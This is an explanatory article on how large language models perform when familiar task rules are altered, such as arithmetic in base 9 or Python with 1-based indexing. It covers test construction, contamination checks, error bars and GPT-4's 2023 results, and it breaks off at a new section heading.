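# How Large Language Models Fail When Familiar Rules Are Changed, and How Benchmarks Detect It

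## What it means to change the rules of a task

An altered-rule task is a familiar task with at least one of its usual conditions changed but the same general method of solution. The standard example is adding in base 9 instead of base 10. The digits look the same and carrying works the same way, but a column now overflows at nine. Researchers give such tasks to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find out whether a skill shown under the usual conditions carries over to unusual ones. Scores often fall, sometimes by a lot, and people disagree about why. A model may never have had the general skill, but it may also score lower because the new task is harder or because it had to answer without working through the steps.

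### Training, prompts and scores

A language model is a neural network, a program that takes in text and produces text using a very large number of adjustable numerical settings called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers train it in stages. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous amount of material, much of it from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model poorly predicts what comes next. In post-training, developers refine the model on narrower data or reward it for good outputs, such as correct solutions to maths problems. Developers don't write a rule for addition into the model, so any ability it has to add comes from text containing sums, nearly all of which are in base 10.

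The prompt a user gives a model can be zero-shot, with an instruction and no solved examples, or few-shot, with some solved examples added. Both terms come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's model GPT-3. Its few-shot prompts typically had 10 to 100 examples, though later work often uses fewer. A model may also write out intermediate steps before its answer, called a chain of thought. In 2023 experimenters usually had to ask for these steps. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, often with a setting for how much effort to spend. Writing out the steps matters for a sum in an unusual base, because the model can write down each column and each carry.

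Researchers measure ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Different methods can earn the same high score. For example, three methods would each score 100% on a test of two-digit addition in base 10. The first is a table of every two-digit sum, which would be small because there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. The second is a procedure that carries whenever a column reaches ten, which would also handle longer numbers. The third is a procedure that works in whatever base it is given. Only the third would also pass a test in base 9.

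### How much recall can do

The table is an extreme case, but models do reproduce test material from memory. Developers gather training text from the web, where benchmarks are published, often with their solutions. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies, in the training data. Most developers neither track nor disclose it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

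SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems drawn from public code projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of models from three companies (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash). For some of the problems, each model could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem text. Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a problem's identifier. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly for this reason and partly because many of the automatic checks rejected correct solutions.

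Another way to test whether a model has memorized a question is to give it only the beginning and see whether it can finish the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used this test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. When given the first 60% of each question, the model completed 54.6% of the questions word for word. When given the first 40%, it completed 39.2%.

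An exact completion doesn't always show recall, because the end of a question is sometimes easy to guess. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) tested the method on competition problems from February 2026, which none of its seven models could have seen. Given 80% of the text, the models still completed 6.2% of cases exactly, often because only a stock request such as "Find m+n" remained. Given 40% or 60%, they completed none exactly, so guessing is a poor explanation for the Qwen figures. The method may also miss contamination. Anand found almost no word-for-word recall in models built by further training Qwen2.5-Math, but such a model may keep the benefit of contamination after it can no longer recite the questions.

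Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, produced the effect on purpose. They trained small models from scratch on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which holds 5,000 competition problems with solutions. Up to ten copies made little difference, but at around a hundred, scores rose sharply towards the maximum. The researchers then either reworded the problems and kept the numbers, or changed the numbers and kept the wording. Both changes brought scores back down to those of models trained on no copies, which were practically zero. The largest of these models had 344 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and had no way of solving competition problems except recall. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much recall contributes to the score of a large model that can also do mathematics.

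Researchers call test items in-distribution when they resemble the training data and out-of-distribution when they do not. Good in-distribution results have often failed to predict good results on harder forms of generalisation, according to *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022). The distinction was easier to apply when researchers trained a model on one part of a known dataset and tested it on the rest. It is hard to say what lies outside the training data of a model that has processed a large share of the public web. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a way round this problem, though it is not possible with commercial models. Researchers can take a model trained from scratch only on simple stories generated by GPT-4, which should contain no typing errors, and test it on misspelt words.

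### A task as a function of an input and a world

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) changed the conditions under which models had to handle familiar inputs, rather than looking for inputs they had never met, and found lower scores across eleven tasks. Its notation separates the input from the conditions. A task is a function f_w: X → Y, which takes an input x and returns an output y. The subscript w stands for the "world", meaning the conditions under which the function is applied. In arithmetic, w includes the number base. In Python, it includes the convention that the first item of a list has position 0. The default world, or the default rules, is the set of conditions behind most examples of the task in written text.

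Let f be addition and let x be the pair 27 and 62. Under the default rules, 7 + 2 is 9 and 2 + 6 is 8, so f_w(x) is 89. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so 7 + 2 gives 0 with a carry of 1. The next column, 2 + 6 + 1, also gives 0 with a carry of 1, so the answer is 100. (The base-9 numerals 27, 62 and 100 equal 25, 56 and 81 in base 10, and 25 + 56 is 81.) Both calculations follow the same steps and differ only in the point at which a column overflows. The number 89 is the default answer, the one that would be right under the default rules, but it isn't a valid numeral in base 9 because it contains the digit 9.

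A test with new inputs keeps w at base 10 and replaces 27 + 62 with, say, 45 + 38. A test with new rules keeps 27 and 62 but changes w. The table of sums and the carry-at-ten procedure both pass the first test and fail the second.

For the model's own answer Wu and colleagues write

```
h(f, w, x) = arg max over y' of P_LM( y' | prompt_f(f, x), prompt_w(w) )
```

which means: of all possible outputs y', take the one to which the language model gives the highest probability after a prompt that describes the task, the input and the world. In practice the program that generates the text only approximates this maximum. The comparison of interest is between h under the default w and h under the altered w. If the function is about equally hard in both worlds, Wu and colleagues argue, a difference in score shows that the model has fitted itself too closely to the default version.

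That condition matters because changing the rules can also change how hard the task is. The sum above needs no carries in base 10 but two in base 9, where its answer is also a digit longer. Wu and colleagues accept that base-9 sums have more digits on average and that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. The difference in difficulty is small for this sum but much larger in some other tasks.

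*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines covariate shift, a term from statistics, as a change in how often different inputs occur, p(x), while the relation between an input and its right answer, p(y | x), stays the same. New sums in base 10 fit this definition, but a switch to base 9 does not, because 27 + 62 then has a different answer. The distinction is less sharp for a language model, which receives both the input x and the rules w as text in one prompt. A typical prompt from the 2023 experiments states that all numbers are in base 11, lists the eleven digits, and asks for 59 + 37. If the whole prompt counts as the input, the relation between input and right answer has not changed. The input now includes a rule that seldom appears in training text.

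Altered rules need not be absent from the training data. Wu and colleagues did not look for rules outside human experience or try to guarantee that no training text contained them. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16. The languages MATLAB and R number list positions from 1 rather than 0. Chess with the knights and bishops swapped, another of the 2023 tasks, is a starting position in the established variant Chess960. An altered rule is less common than the default one, and some altered rules are much less common than others. A good score on an altered rule may therefore partly reflect recall, and a measured fall in score may be smaller than the fall on a rule absent from the training data.

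### Five changes that are easy to confuse

Researchers often call altered-rule tasks "counterfactual tasks". They also use "counterfactual" for several other changes to a test, and they often cite results from one kind of change in arguments about another.

The mildest change gives the model new numbers or new wording under the same rules, so only the input x changes. For example, 45 + 38 might replace 27 + 62, or a word problem about apples might be retold with pears. The modified problems of Schaeffer and colleagues are of this kind. A model that fails has probably memorised particular items, or is sensitive to details of phrasing that should not matter. It may pass and still be unable to add in any base but ten.

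Altering a rule changes w but not the procedure. The base-9 sum is one example, and another is finding the finger positions for a chord on a guitar with one string tuned to a different note.

Some tasks change one condition of a famous puzzle. In one such puzzle, a farmer has to get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds the farmer and one of the three, and the well-known solution takes seven crossings. If the boat can hold all of them, one crossing is enough. In the notation above, the changed puzzle is a new x that closely resembles an x that appears many times in training text along with its solution. Changes like this make the puzzle easier, so a wrong answer can't be explained by added difficulty, as a wrong answer to a base-9 sum could be.

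A task can change the facts but keep the rules of inference by using premises that are false in the real world. For example, if all headphones are mammals, and all mammals breathe, then all headphones breathe. The argument is valid even though its first premise is false. Wu and colleagues count facts such as whether headphones are mammals as part of w, and one of their eleven tasks uses false premises. But they point out that a model could replace "headphones" with "dogs", solve the ordinary problem, and never reason from the false premise. Base-9 addition has no such easy shortcut, because converting the numbers to base 10 and back takes more work than the sum itself.

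The last kind is the causal "what if" about an event, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) collects 220 such questions in a benchmark called WhatIfBench. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models tested, with 64.62 points out of 100. These questions have no single right answer, so the researchers had another model grade the causal steps in each reply and check the reply against a list of requirements. By contrast, a base-9 sum has one right answer, which a few lines of code can check, and anyone can work out beforehand what a model would write if it ignored the new base.

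## How an altered-rule test is built and scored

An altered-rule test has two halves, one under the default rules and one with a rule changed. The result is the difference between a model's scores on the two halves. This difference is hard to interpret unless the halves are alike in everything except the rule, and most of the work of building a test goes into matching them. Two-digit addition in base 9 is a convenient example because it is small enough to count every possible item.

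### From a familiar task to an unfamiliar one

An altered-rule test starts with a task that the model already does well. If a model gets only half of its base-10 sums right, a low score in base 9 may come from the same weakness, so it is weak evidence that the change of base caused the errors. Wu and colleagues used two-digit addition, on which GPT-3 had come close to a perfect score in 2020.

The researcher then writes down the default rules and changes one of them. For addition, the rules include the base, the value of each digit, the order of the digits and the meaning of the plus sign. If two of these changed at once, nobody could tell which change had lowered the score. The new rule should also leave the solving procedure the same, as a new base does but some other changes don't. For example, *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) alters arithmetic in nine ways, one of which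 makes the plus sign mean multiplication, so the solver needs a different procedure, though a familiar one.

Changing a single rule can take some care. For their programming task, Wu and colleagues invented ThonPy, a version of Python with list positions counted from 1 instead of 0, and they had to decide how this affects everything else that depends on positions. Negative positions, which count back from the end of a list, stay the same. The built-in function that numbers the items of a list starts from 1. Dictionaries, which look up values by key rather than position, don't change, so a programmer can't translate ThonPy into Python just by subtracting 1 from every number in square brackets.

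Next, a program generates the items. A number called the seed determines its random choices, so the same seed always produces the same test and a new seed produces a different one. The program also computes the right answers. In Python, int("27", 9) reads 27 as a base-9 numeral, and a short loop writes the total back in base 9. The same program can compute the default answer and store it beside the right one.

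Finally, the model receives both halves with matched prompts. In the addition test by Wu and colleagues, the prompt names the base and lists its digits, even for base 10. The two prompts differ only in the base and the list of digits, so no other wording can explain a difference in score. Such a close match isn't always possible. The ThonPy prompt has a long paragraph of explanation and ten example statements, while the Python prompt has a line or two of instructions, so some of the drop in score on that task could come from the longer prompt.

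Researchers still use this design. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on arithmetic in base 7 and base 10. Each combination of base, operation (addition or multiplication) and length (one to ten digits) had 50 problems, and each model tried every problem 32 times.

### Items on which both rules agree

23 + 45 is 68 in both base 10 and base 9, because neither column reaches 9 and so there is nothing to carry. A model that ignores the switch to base 9 therefore still gets this item right.

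The sum of two two-digit base-9 numerals has the same written answer in base 9 and base 10 exactly when the digits in each column add up to 8 or less. The last digit of each numeral runs from 0 to 8, so the right-hand column has 9 × 9 = 81 possible pairs of digits, of which 45 add up to 8 or less. The first digit runs from 1 to 8, so the left-hand column has 8 × 8 = 64 possible pairs, of which 28 add up to 8 or less. The answer is therefore the same in both bases for 45 × 28 = 1,260 of the 81 × 64 = 5,184 possible sums, or 24.3%. A model that adds perfectly in base 10 and ignores the instruction to use base 9 would score about 24% on a random sample of these sums.

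The other 3,924 sums are discriminating items, meaning that the right answer differs from the default answer. The same model would score zero on these. Wu and colleagues sampled 1,000 sums for each base separately and, for every base except 10, kept only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer. Their base-9 scores therefore give no credit for ignoring the rule.

The filter removes the easiest sums from the base-9 half, because it removes exactly those that need no carrying. The base-10 half kept its easy sums, which make up 24.4% of all two-digit sums in base 10. If sampling was otherwise uniform, a base-10 item involved 1.05 carries on average and a base-9 item 1.39, counting a carry out of the left-hand column. About 60% of the base-10 answers had three digits, compared with 81% of the base-9 answers. The difference is modest, but it makes the altered half harder for a reason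 unrelated to the unfamiliar base.

In programming, the choice of items made a much larger difference to the result. HumanEval is a set of 164 short problems in which a model writes a Python function from a description and an automatic check runs the function on test cases. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the problems once in Python and once in ThonPy. Many of the problems don't depend on list positions. To find those that do, Wu and colleagues ran each reference solution unchanged with positions counted from 1. The solution failed its tests in 53 of the 164 problems, and these are the discriminating items. The scores below are pass@1, the expected percentage of problems a model solves in a single attempt, estimated here from 50 attempts per problem. The last row follows from the other two by subtraction.

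| HumanEval problems | Number | Python | ThonPy | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 164 | 87.4% | 68.2% | 19.2 |
| Discriminating | 53 | 82.5% | 40.5% | 42.0 |
| All others | 111 | 89.7% | 81.4% | 8.3 |

GPT-4's score fell by about a fifth on the full set but by about half on the problems where the new rule matters, so the full-set result alone understates the rule's effect. The score also fell, though by less, on the other 111 problems, even though the ordinary Python solution would have passed there. GPT-4 may have shifted positions where no shift was needed, or it may have used positions to solve some problems where the reference solution doesn't.

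In a second programming task, the model had to state what a given program prints. Of the 969 test cases that still ran under the new rule, only 113 had a different output than in ordinary Python. Wu and colleagues scored only those 113, because a model that correctly read every program as ordinary Python would have scored 88% on all 969.

A benchmark can also keep questions whose ordinary answer is still correct under the altered rules, as long as it reports how many there are. In the benchmark by O'Brien and colleagues, this is true of about 20% of the questions, so a model that ignores the altered rules and gives the ordinary answer every time scores about 20%. Some of the rules leave particular numbers unchanged. For example, rotating the digits of 52 by two places gives 52 again.

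### The gap and the default-answer rate

Two numbers summarise the result.

```
default-altered gap  = accuracy under the default rules
                       − accuracy under the altered rules

default-answer rate  = number of default answers given
                       ÷ number of discriminating items in the altered half
```

The gap measures how much accuracy the model lost, and the default-answer rate helps explain how. Suppose two models each get 98% of their sums right in base 10 and 40% in base 9, on 100 discriminating items. Both have a gap of 58 points. In base 9, the first model gives the base-10 answer to 55 items and some other wrong answer to 5, while the second has these counts reversed. The first is mostly adding in base 10. The second is trying to add in base 9 but making mistakes, so practice or more careful working might help it but would not help the first. O'Brien and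 colleagues sort responses along these lines, into correct answers, reversions to ordinary arithmetic, new errors and replies their program could not read.

A model can give the default answer without using the default rule. In base 9, 25 + 36 is 62, and the default answer is 61. A model that works in base 9 but makes the last digit one too low also writes 61. In 588 of the 3,924 discriminating sums (15%), the default answer differs from the right answer only in having a last digit that is one lower. In another 1,068 (27%), the default answer contains a 9, which correct base-9 working never produces. To get a clean default-answer rate, a researcher could report the rate on the sums whose default answer contains a 9 separately.

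The number of items limits what a gap can show. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of that share, its typical distance from the model's true accuracy, is

```
SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )
```

The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 of these standard errors to each side of the observed difference.

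If a model gets 45 of 50 sums right in base 10 and 40 of 50 in base 9, the gap is 10 points. The standard errors are 4.2 and 5.7 points, which combine to 7.1, so the 95% interval runs from −4 to 24 points. The results are therefore compatible with either no gap or a large one. With 1,000 sums in each half and the same percentages, the interval would run from 7 to 13 points. Larger gaps can be detected with fewer items. The 42-point fall on the 53 HumanEval problems has a margin of about 17 points by this formula. The true margin is probably smaller, because 50 attempts per problem make each problem's score steadier than a single right or wrong answer.

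Running the same items in both halves can narrow the interval. Miller recommends this for comparing two models, and the same reasoning applies to one model under two sets of rules. The researcher computes the standard error of the item-by-item differences, so variation that affects both halves alike cancels out. If the model in the example above gets the same 40 sums right in both bases and another 5 right only in base 10, the interval shrinks to between 2 and 18 points.

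More attempts at the same problems help only up to a point, because they reduce the noise from the model's own randomness but not the noise from the choice of problems. Miller shows that if the problems' difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, making K attempts per problem multiplies the variance by (1 + 2/K)/3, relative to one attempt each. By that formula, 50 problems with 32 attempts each (1,600 attempts in total), as in each cell of the base-7 experiment by Liu and colleagues, provide about as much information as 141 problems attempted once.

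These formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which describes averages over large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true accuracies and found that the formulas give intervals that are too narrow for small samples. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The problem is worst near 0% and 100%, and altered-rule tests are designed to have default scores near 100%. If a model gets 50 out of 50 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies that its true accuracy is certain to be 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a 1927 formula that avoids this problem. For the same score, the Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%.

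### Comprehension checks

Even a large, precisely measured gap doesn't show whether the model understood the new rule. A comprehension check tests this with an easy side question that has different answers under the default and altered rules. For base 9, Wu and colleagues ask which number follows 78. The answer is 80 in base 9 and 79 in base 10. The check uses the same description of the new rule as the main task. If the model passes the check but fails the sums, the description was clear enough for it to act on, and the failure must lie in the addition.

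The check for each base has 200 questions. Half use numbers ending in the base's highest digit, where the next number needs a carry, and half use numbers ending in 0, where it doesn't. A model that always carries fails the second half, while a model that ignores the base and counts in base 10 fails the first half and scores 50%. Two of the four 2023 models, Claude and PaLM-2, scored close to 50% in base 9, so their failures at base-9 addition are harder to interpret than those of GPT-4, which scored 90% on the check.

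A model that passes the check may still fail to apply the rule during the main task. The check usually comes in a separate prompt, so a model that counts correctly from 78 to 80 in base 9 may not use base 9 in the second column of a sum. For some tasks, Wu and colleagues put the check and the task in the same prompt. For example, when they asked for a drawing of a house rotated by 180 degrees, they also asked for a line at the top of the picture, which should end up at the bottom. The wording of the check and the task can also differ. In the arithmetic test, the counting prompt includes an instruction to count through the few preceding numbers first, but the addition prompt doesn't.

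Failing the check is also inconclusive. There is no objective test of whether the side question is easier than the task, and Wu and colleagues say they relied on intuition. In their check for ThonPy, the model has to work out what a line of code prints, such as the fourth character of a short string, so it might understand the rule and still get the code wrong. Some checks also have very few questions. In the one for chess with swapped knights and bishops, the model has to give the starting squares of eight pieces, 15 times each. The 120 replies cover only eight questions, and replies to the same question are not independent evidence.

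### Difficulty and auxiliary skills

A model may also understand the new rule but score lower because the altered task is harder. Base 11 has an additional digit, usually written A, so there are 121 single-digit sums to know instead of the 100 in base 10. Base 9 has only 81, and its extra difficulty comes from longer answers.

Wu and colleagues chose bases close to 10 partly to keep the difficulty similar. Testing on both sides of 10 helps check whether longer answers or an extra digit caused the drop in scores. If longer answers caused the drop in base 9, base 11 should be slightly easier than base 10, because its answers are slightly shorter. If the extra digit caused the drop in base 11, base 9 should be easier than base 10, because it uses one fewer digit. Neither explanation easily accounts for a drop in both bases.

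A researcher can go further and match each altered item with a default item of similar difficulty. The base-9 sum 27 + 62 has two carries and a three-digit answer. The base-10 sum 58 + 67 = 125 does too, so it is a better match than 27 + 62 in base 10, which has no carries. A researcher can also make the default task harder until it clearly takes more work than the altered one. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 got 83.4% of four-digit sums right in base 10 but 38.6% of two-digit sums right in base 9, a difference that a few extra carries can't explain.

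Matching problems by the number of carries assumes that the model adds column by column. A model that converts both numbers to base 10, adds them and converts the result back is doing a longer task, however many carries there are. Wu and colleagues discuss this problem for the task of naming a note of a well-known tune in an unusual key. The model could remember the tune as a series of steps in a scale and start from the new key, which is equally hard in any key. It could also recall the note in the usual key and then shift it, as musicians often do, which adds a step. They reply that the model is free to choose its method, so a model that always goes through the usual key is in a way tied to it. This defence is reasonable, but it changes what the gap measures. A model that converts correctly most of the time has transferred some of its skill, even if its method is roundabout.

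Sometimes the extra work requires a separate skill. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrow an idea from developmental psychology, where researchers have long argued over whether a child who fails a test lacks the ability being tested or can't cope with the test's other demands. They tested language models on abilities such as analogical reasoning and judging grammar, comparing more and less demanding methods for the same ability. The more demanding methods gave lower scores, and the difference was greatest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. An altered-rule task can add such demands unintentionally. For example, arithmetic in base 11 requires the model to treat a letter as a digit. In tests of analogies with a scrambled alphabet, researchers have disagreed over whether models fail at the analogy or at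 counting along the new alphabet.

The usual control is to test the auxiliary skill by itself. If a model correctly answers A + 5 in base 11 (the answer is 14), the letter digit is less likely to explain its failures at longer sums. It could still explain them, because a model may have a skill in isolation but fail to use it within a larger task. A second control is to add the same demand to the default half, for example by writing one of the ten ordinary digits as a letter in base 10 as well. Both halves then include the same difficulty, though the base-10 half is no longer quite the familiar task.

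### Time to reason, and people as a comparison

How much a model reasons before it answers also affects the gap. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) asked small reasoning models questions such as what 6 + 3 is in base 7 (the answer is 12). The models had been trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, and of DeepSeek-V3. By default, they mostly worked straight through the problem without checking. When the researchers forced the reply to begin with a word such as "Okay", the models tended to go back over their steps, and accuracy rose by up to 60%. Since the models and questions were the same, at least part of the original shortfall came from how the models approached the problems rather than from an inability to solve them.

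A test can allow for this by giving both halves a generous length limit and reporting scores at several effort levels. If the gap closes as effort rises, the model had a usable procedure but wasn't applying it. If the gap remains, lack of time is a poor explanation. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, researchers can't show that no prompt would close the gap.

Wu and colleagues accept that people might also do worse under unfamiliar rules, such as adding in base 9, when their time is limited. But they expect that people given enough time to think and revise would do as well as they do under the familiar rules. They compare this to the distinction in linguistics between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker manages on a given occasion. They didn't test people on these tasks, so their expectation remains a hypothesis.

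A human comparison group would show how much harder the altered version is for someone who certainly understands the rule. If people lose 5 points and a model loses 50, extra difficulty is unlikely to explain most of the model's loss. If people lose 45, the model's gap is much less interesting. But the comparison depends on the test conditions. People may be bored, slow or unpractised at typing answers in the required form, and it is unclear what counts as equal time for a person and a program. O'Brien and colleagues gave this as one reason for not measuring human performance, along with the cost. Some of their prompts contained hundreds of worked examples, which a person would have to read. Wu and colleagues also question whether human scores are the right standard. A general adding procedure should work in base 9 even if people find base 9 awkward, but that argument doesn't help to distinguish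 a missing procedure from a harder task.

### Fresh items against contamination

Generating new items from a new seed prevents a model from repeating memorized answers to a published test. Wu and colleagues released their generated items together with the models' responses, so the training data of any model trained since 2023 may include them.

For very small tasks, a new seed gives less protection than it seems to. Base 9 has only 3,924 discriminating two-digit sums, so two independent samples of 1,000 would share about 255. A training set could easily include all 3,924 with their answers, and a model trained on it could pass by looking answers up, as in base 10. Four-digit sums allow about 34 million possible pairs, but they also need more steps, so the default half must use four-digit sums too.

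A model may also have seen the rule itself in training, even if the test uses new numbers. A model trained on many base-9 exercises will show a small gap in base 9, but it may have learned base 9 as a second special case. A researcher could check by testing the same model in a base that is less likely to have appeared in the exercises, such as base 13. The model might do worse there because base 13 uses letters as digits, so the default half of the test again needs to include the same difficulty.

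## The first broad test: eleven tasks with altered rules

In 2023 Wu and colleagues at MIT and Boston University tried the altered-rule design on eleven tasks. They presented the work at a computational linguistics conference in June 2024, according to MIT News' *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated*. Other researchers have since used the same kinds of task. For example, *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) again covers addition in bases 8 and 16, and code whose list positions start from 1.

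The models are long out of date. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, Claude 1.3 from Anthropic, and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2, using versions from spring 2023. None was a reasoning model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives shutdown dates of 13 September 2024 for that version of GPT-3.5 and 26 March 2026 for that version of GPT-4. Claude 1.3 retired on 6 November 2024, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and Google closed its PaLM interface in August 2024. The scores below are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do, but they still matter because later arguments about altered rules start from them.

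### The tasks and GPT-4's scores

Four of the eleven tasks are two-digit addition, writing programs in ThonPy, working out what a ThonPy program prints, and logic with false premises. The other seven are more varied.

In the word-order task, the model has to name the main verb and its subject in a sentence rearranged into one of the five orders that English doesn't normally use, such as verb-object-subject. In the drawing task, it writes code that draws an object upside down or turned on its side. In one of the two music tasks, it gives the finger positions for a chord on a guitar or ukulele with retuned strings. In the other, it names a particular note of a famous tune in an unusual key.

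The room task places the model in the middle of a room with three objects, each in a stated compass direction. The prompt defines each direction as a step on a grid. By default, north is (0, −1), south is (0, 1), east is (1, 0) and west is (−1, 0), because much image software counts rows downwards from the top. The altered versions assign these steps to different directions. The model gives the objects' coordinates, and a room counts as correct only if all three are right. Guessing would achieve this about 17% of the time.

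In the chess task, the model judges whether a four-move opening is legal. Of the 400 openings, half are legal only from the usual starting position and half only with the knights and bishops swapped, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

In the card game SET, each card has a number, a colour, a shape and a shading, with three possible values for each. Three cards form a set if, on every attribute, their values are either all the same or all different. The altered rule changes only the condition on number, so that two of the cards must share a number and the third must have a different one. The model sees twelve cards that contain only one set. It is told two of the cards in that set and has to name the third.

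The table shows GPT-4's accuracy when it was prompted to think step by step. The last column shows its score on the comprehension check for the altered rule.

| Task | Altered rule | Default | Altered | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Two-digit addition | Base 16 | 98.2% | 74.0% | 100% |
| Stating what code prints | List positions start from 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
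| Finding verb and subject | Five other word orders (average) | 76.0% | 68.6% | 97.0% |
| Drawing objects | Upside down | 86.0% | 51.0% | 99.0% |
| Guitar chords | Two strings retuned | 42.5% | 10.0% | 100% |
| Notes of famous tunes | Keys other than C major | 64.3% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
| Chess openings | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| SET | Number rule inverted | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
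| Objects in a room | Directions rotated by 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |

GPT-4 did worse under every altered rule in the table, by between 7 and 89 points. It still beat chance on most tasks, but its 53.6% on chess has a 95% interval of 49% to 59%, which includes the 50% expected by chance. On that task, it may have been guessing or giving nearly the same answer every time.

GPT-4 did worse than guessing in the rotated rooms. The rotation reverses every direction, so a model that kept the usual directions would put each object on the wrong side and get no room right. GPT-4 probably made similar mistakes in many rooms, but not with every object, since it placed 36% of them correctly.

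The guitar result is weaker evidence than the others. GPT-4 got fewer than half of the chords right in standard tuning, so it had no reliable skill to transfer to altered tunings.

The other three models usually did worse on both versions of a task. In base 9, with step-by-step prompts, GPT-3.5 scored 9.8%, Claude 0.9% and PaLM-2 0.6%. They also failed more comprehension checks. GPT-3.5 scored only 26% on the ThonPy check, so its score of 10.6% on the main task may just mean it hadn't understood the rule.

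### What the comprehension scores are worth

GPT-4 scored above 90% on nearly all the checks. These scores are better evidence on some tasks than on others that it understood the rules but couldn't use them. In the room task, the check asks for the four direction steps, which the prompt has just listed, so GPT-4 could pass by copying them.

In the SET check, which is more demanding, the model must judge whether three given cards form a set under the altered rule. No three cards form a set under both rules. GPT-4 got 96% of these right, so it could apply the altered rule to cards it was given, though it often failed to find the missing card.

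In the drawing task, the check is a line that should move with the object. In the examples that Wu and colleagues print, GPT-4 turned the line every time but left the house and the penguin unturned. Human judges counted orientation as part of a correct drawing, and their scores suggest this error was common. For objects with a right way up, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 93% upright to 44% upside down. For objects with no right way up, it fell less, from 76% to 58%. Much of the fall therefore came from not turning the object, though some turned drawings were also cruder, including a cake and a unicorn that were hard to make out.

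### Commoner alterations cost less

GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, both of which programmers use, compared with 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11. It did best in base 16 even though that base needs six extra digits, written A to F, which might make it the hardest of the four. Wu and colleagues infer that GPT-4's training data included more examples of base 16.

The room task gives a cleaner comparison, because swapping north and south is exactly as hard as swapping east and west. But GPT-4 scored 71% with north and south swapped and 23% with east and west swapped. Some plotting software, such as matplotlib, numbers the vertical axis upwards rather than downwards, so the north–south swap matches a convention that appears in a lot of code. PaLM-2 did better with this swap (95%) than under the supposed default (84%). The researchers chose the default partly by guessing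 about the training data, and for PaLM-2 they may have guessed wrong.

How common a rule is doesn't fully explain the scores. When rooms were rotated by 180 degrees, PaLM-2 scored 91% and GPT-4 scored 9%, although GPT-4 was the stronger model on most tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that differences in training data may explain the gap. They also cite earlier work in which larger models relied more heavily on their training text when a task contradicted it. Nobody outside the companies can check either explanation, because the companies haven't published the training data.

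The altered rules also differ in how far they are from the default. In the guitar task, GPT-4 scored 24.2% when one string moved from A to B and 10.0% when two strings changed. It scored 25.8% in drop-D, a popular alternative tuning, but each tuning had only 120 chords, so it got just two more right than with the A-to-B change. In arithmetic, being closer to the default didn't help, as bases 9 and 11 are the nearest to 10 and had the lowest scores.

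### Default and altered scores rise and fall together

Wu and colleagues also varied the difficulty of some tasks under both the usual and altered rules. When GPT-4 had to find two missing cards in SET instead of one, its score fell from 100% to 24% under the usual rule and from 61% to 6% under the altered one. Later notes of a tune were generally harder than the first, both in the usual key and in others. Across most tasks, models that did better under the usual rules also did better under the altered ones. Scores on ordinary benchmarks therefore give some indication of performance under altered rules, although the correlation needn't be causal.

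When the numbers being added grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. Wu and colleagues take the smaller drop in base 10 as a sign of memorisation, because a remembered answer doesn't get harder to produce as a sum gets longer.

This argument is weak. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, far too many for GPT-4 to have met most of the sums in training. A simpler account also predicts a slower fall. Suppose a model gets each column right with a fixed probability, independently of the others. Its accuracy on four-digit sums is then the square of its accuracy on two-digit sums:

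```
base 10:   0.982² = 0.964     (GPT-4 scored 0.834)
base 9:    0.386² = 0.149     (GPT-4 scored 0.146)
```

The prediction is almost exact in base 9 but too high in bases 8, 10, 11 and 16, where GPT-4's accuracy fell faster than a fixed error rate would imply. A model that adds column by column, but makes more mistakes per column in base 9 than in base 10, would show the same broad pattern without having memorized any whole sums.

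### Written steps and worked examples

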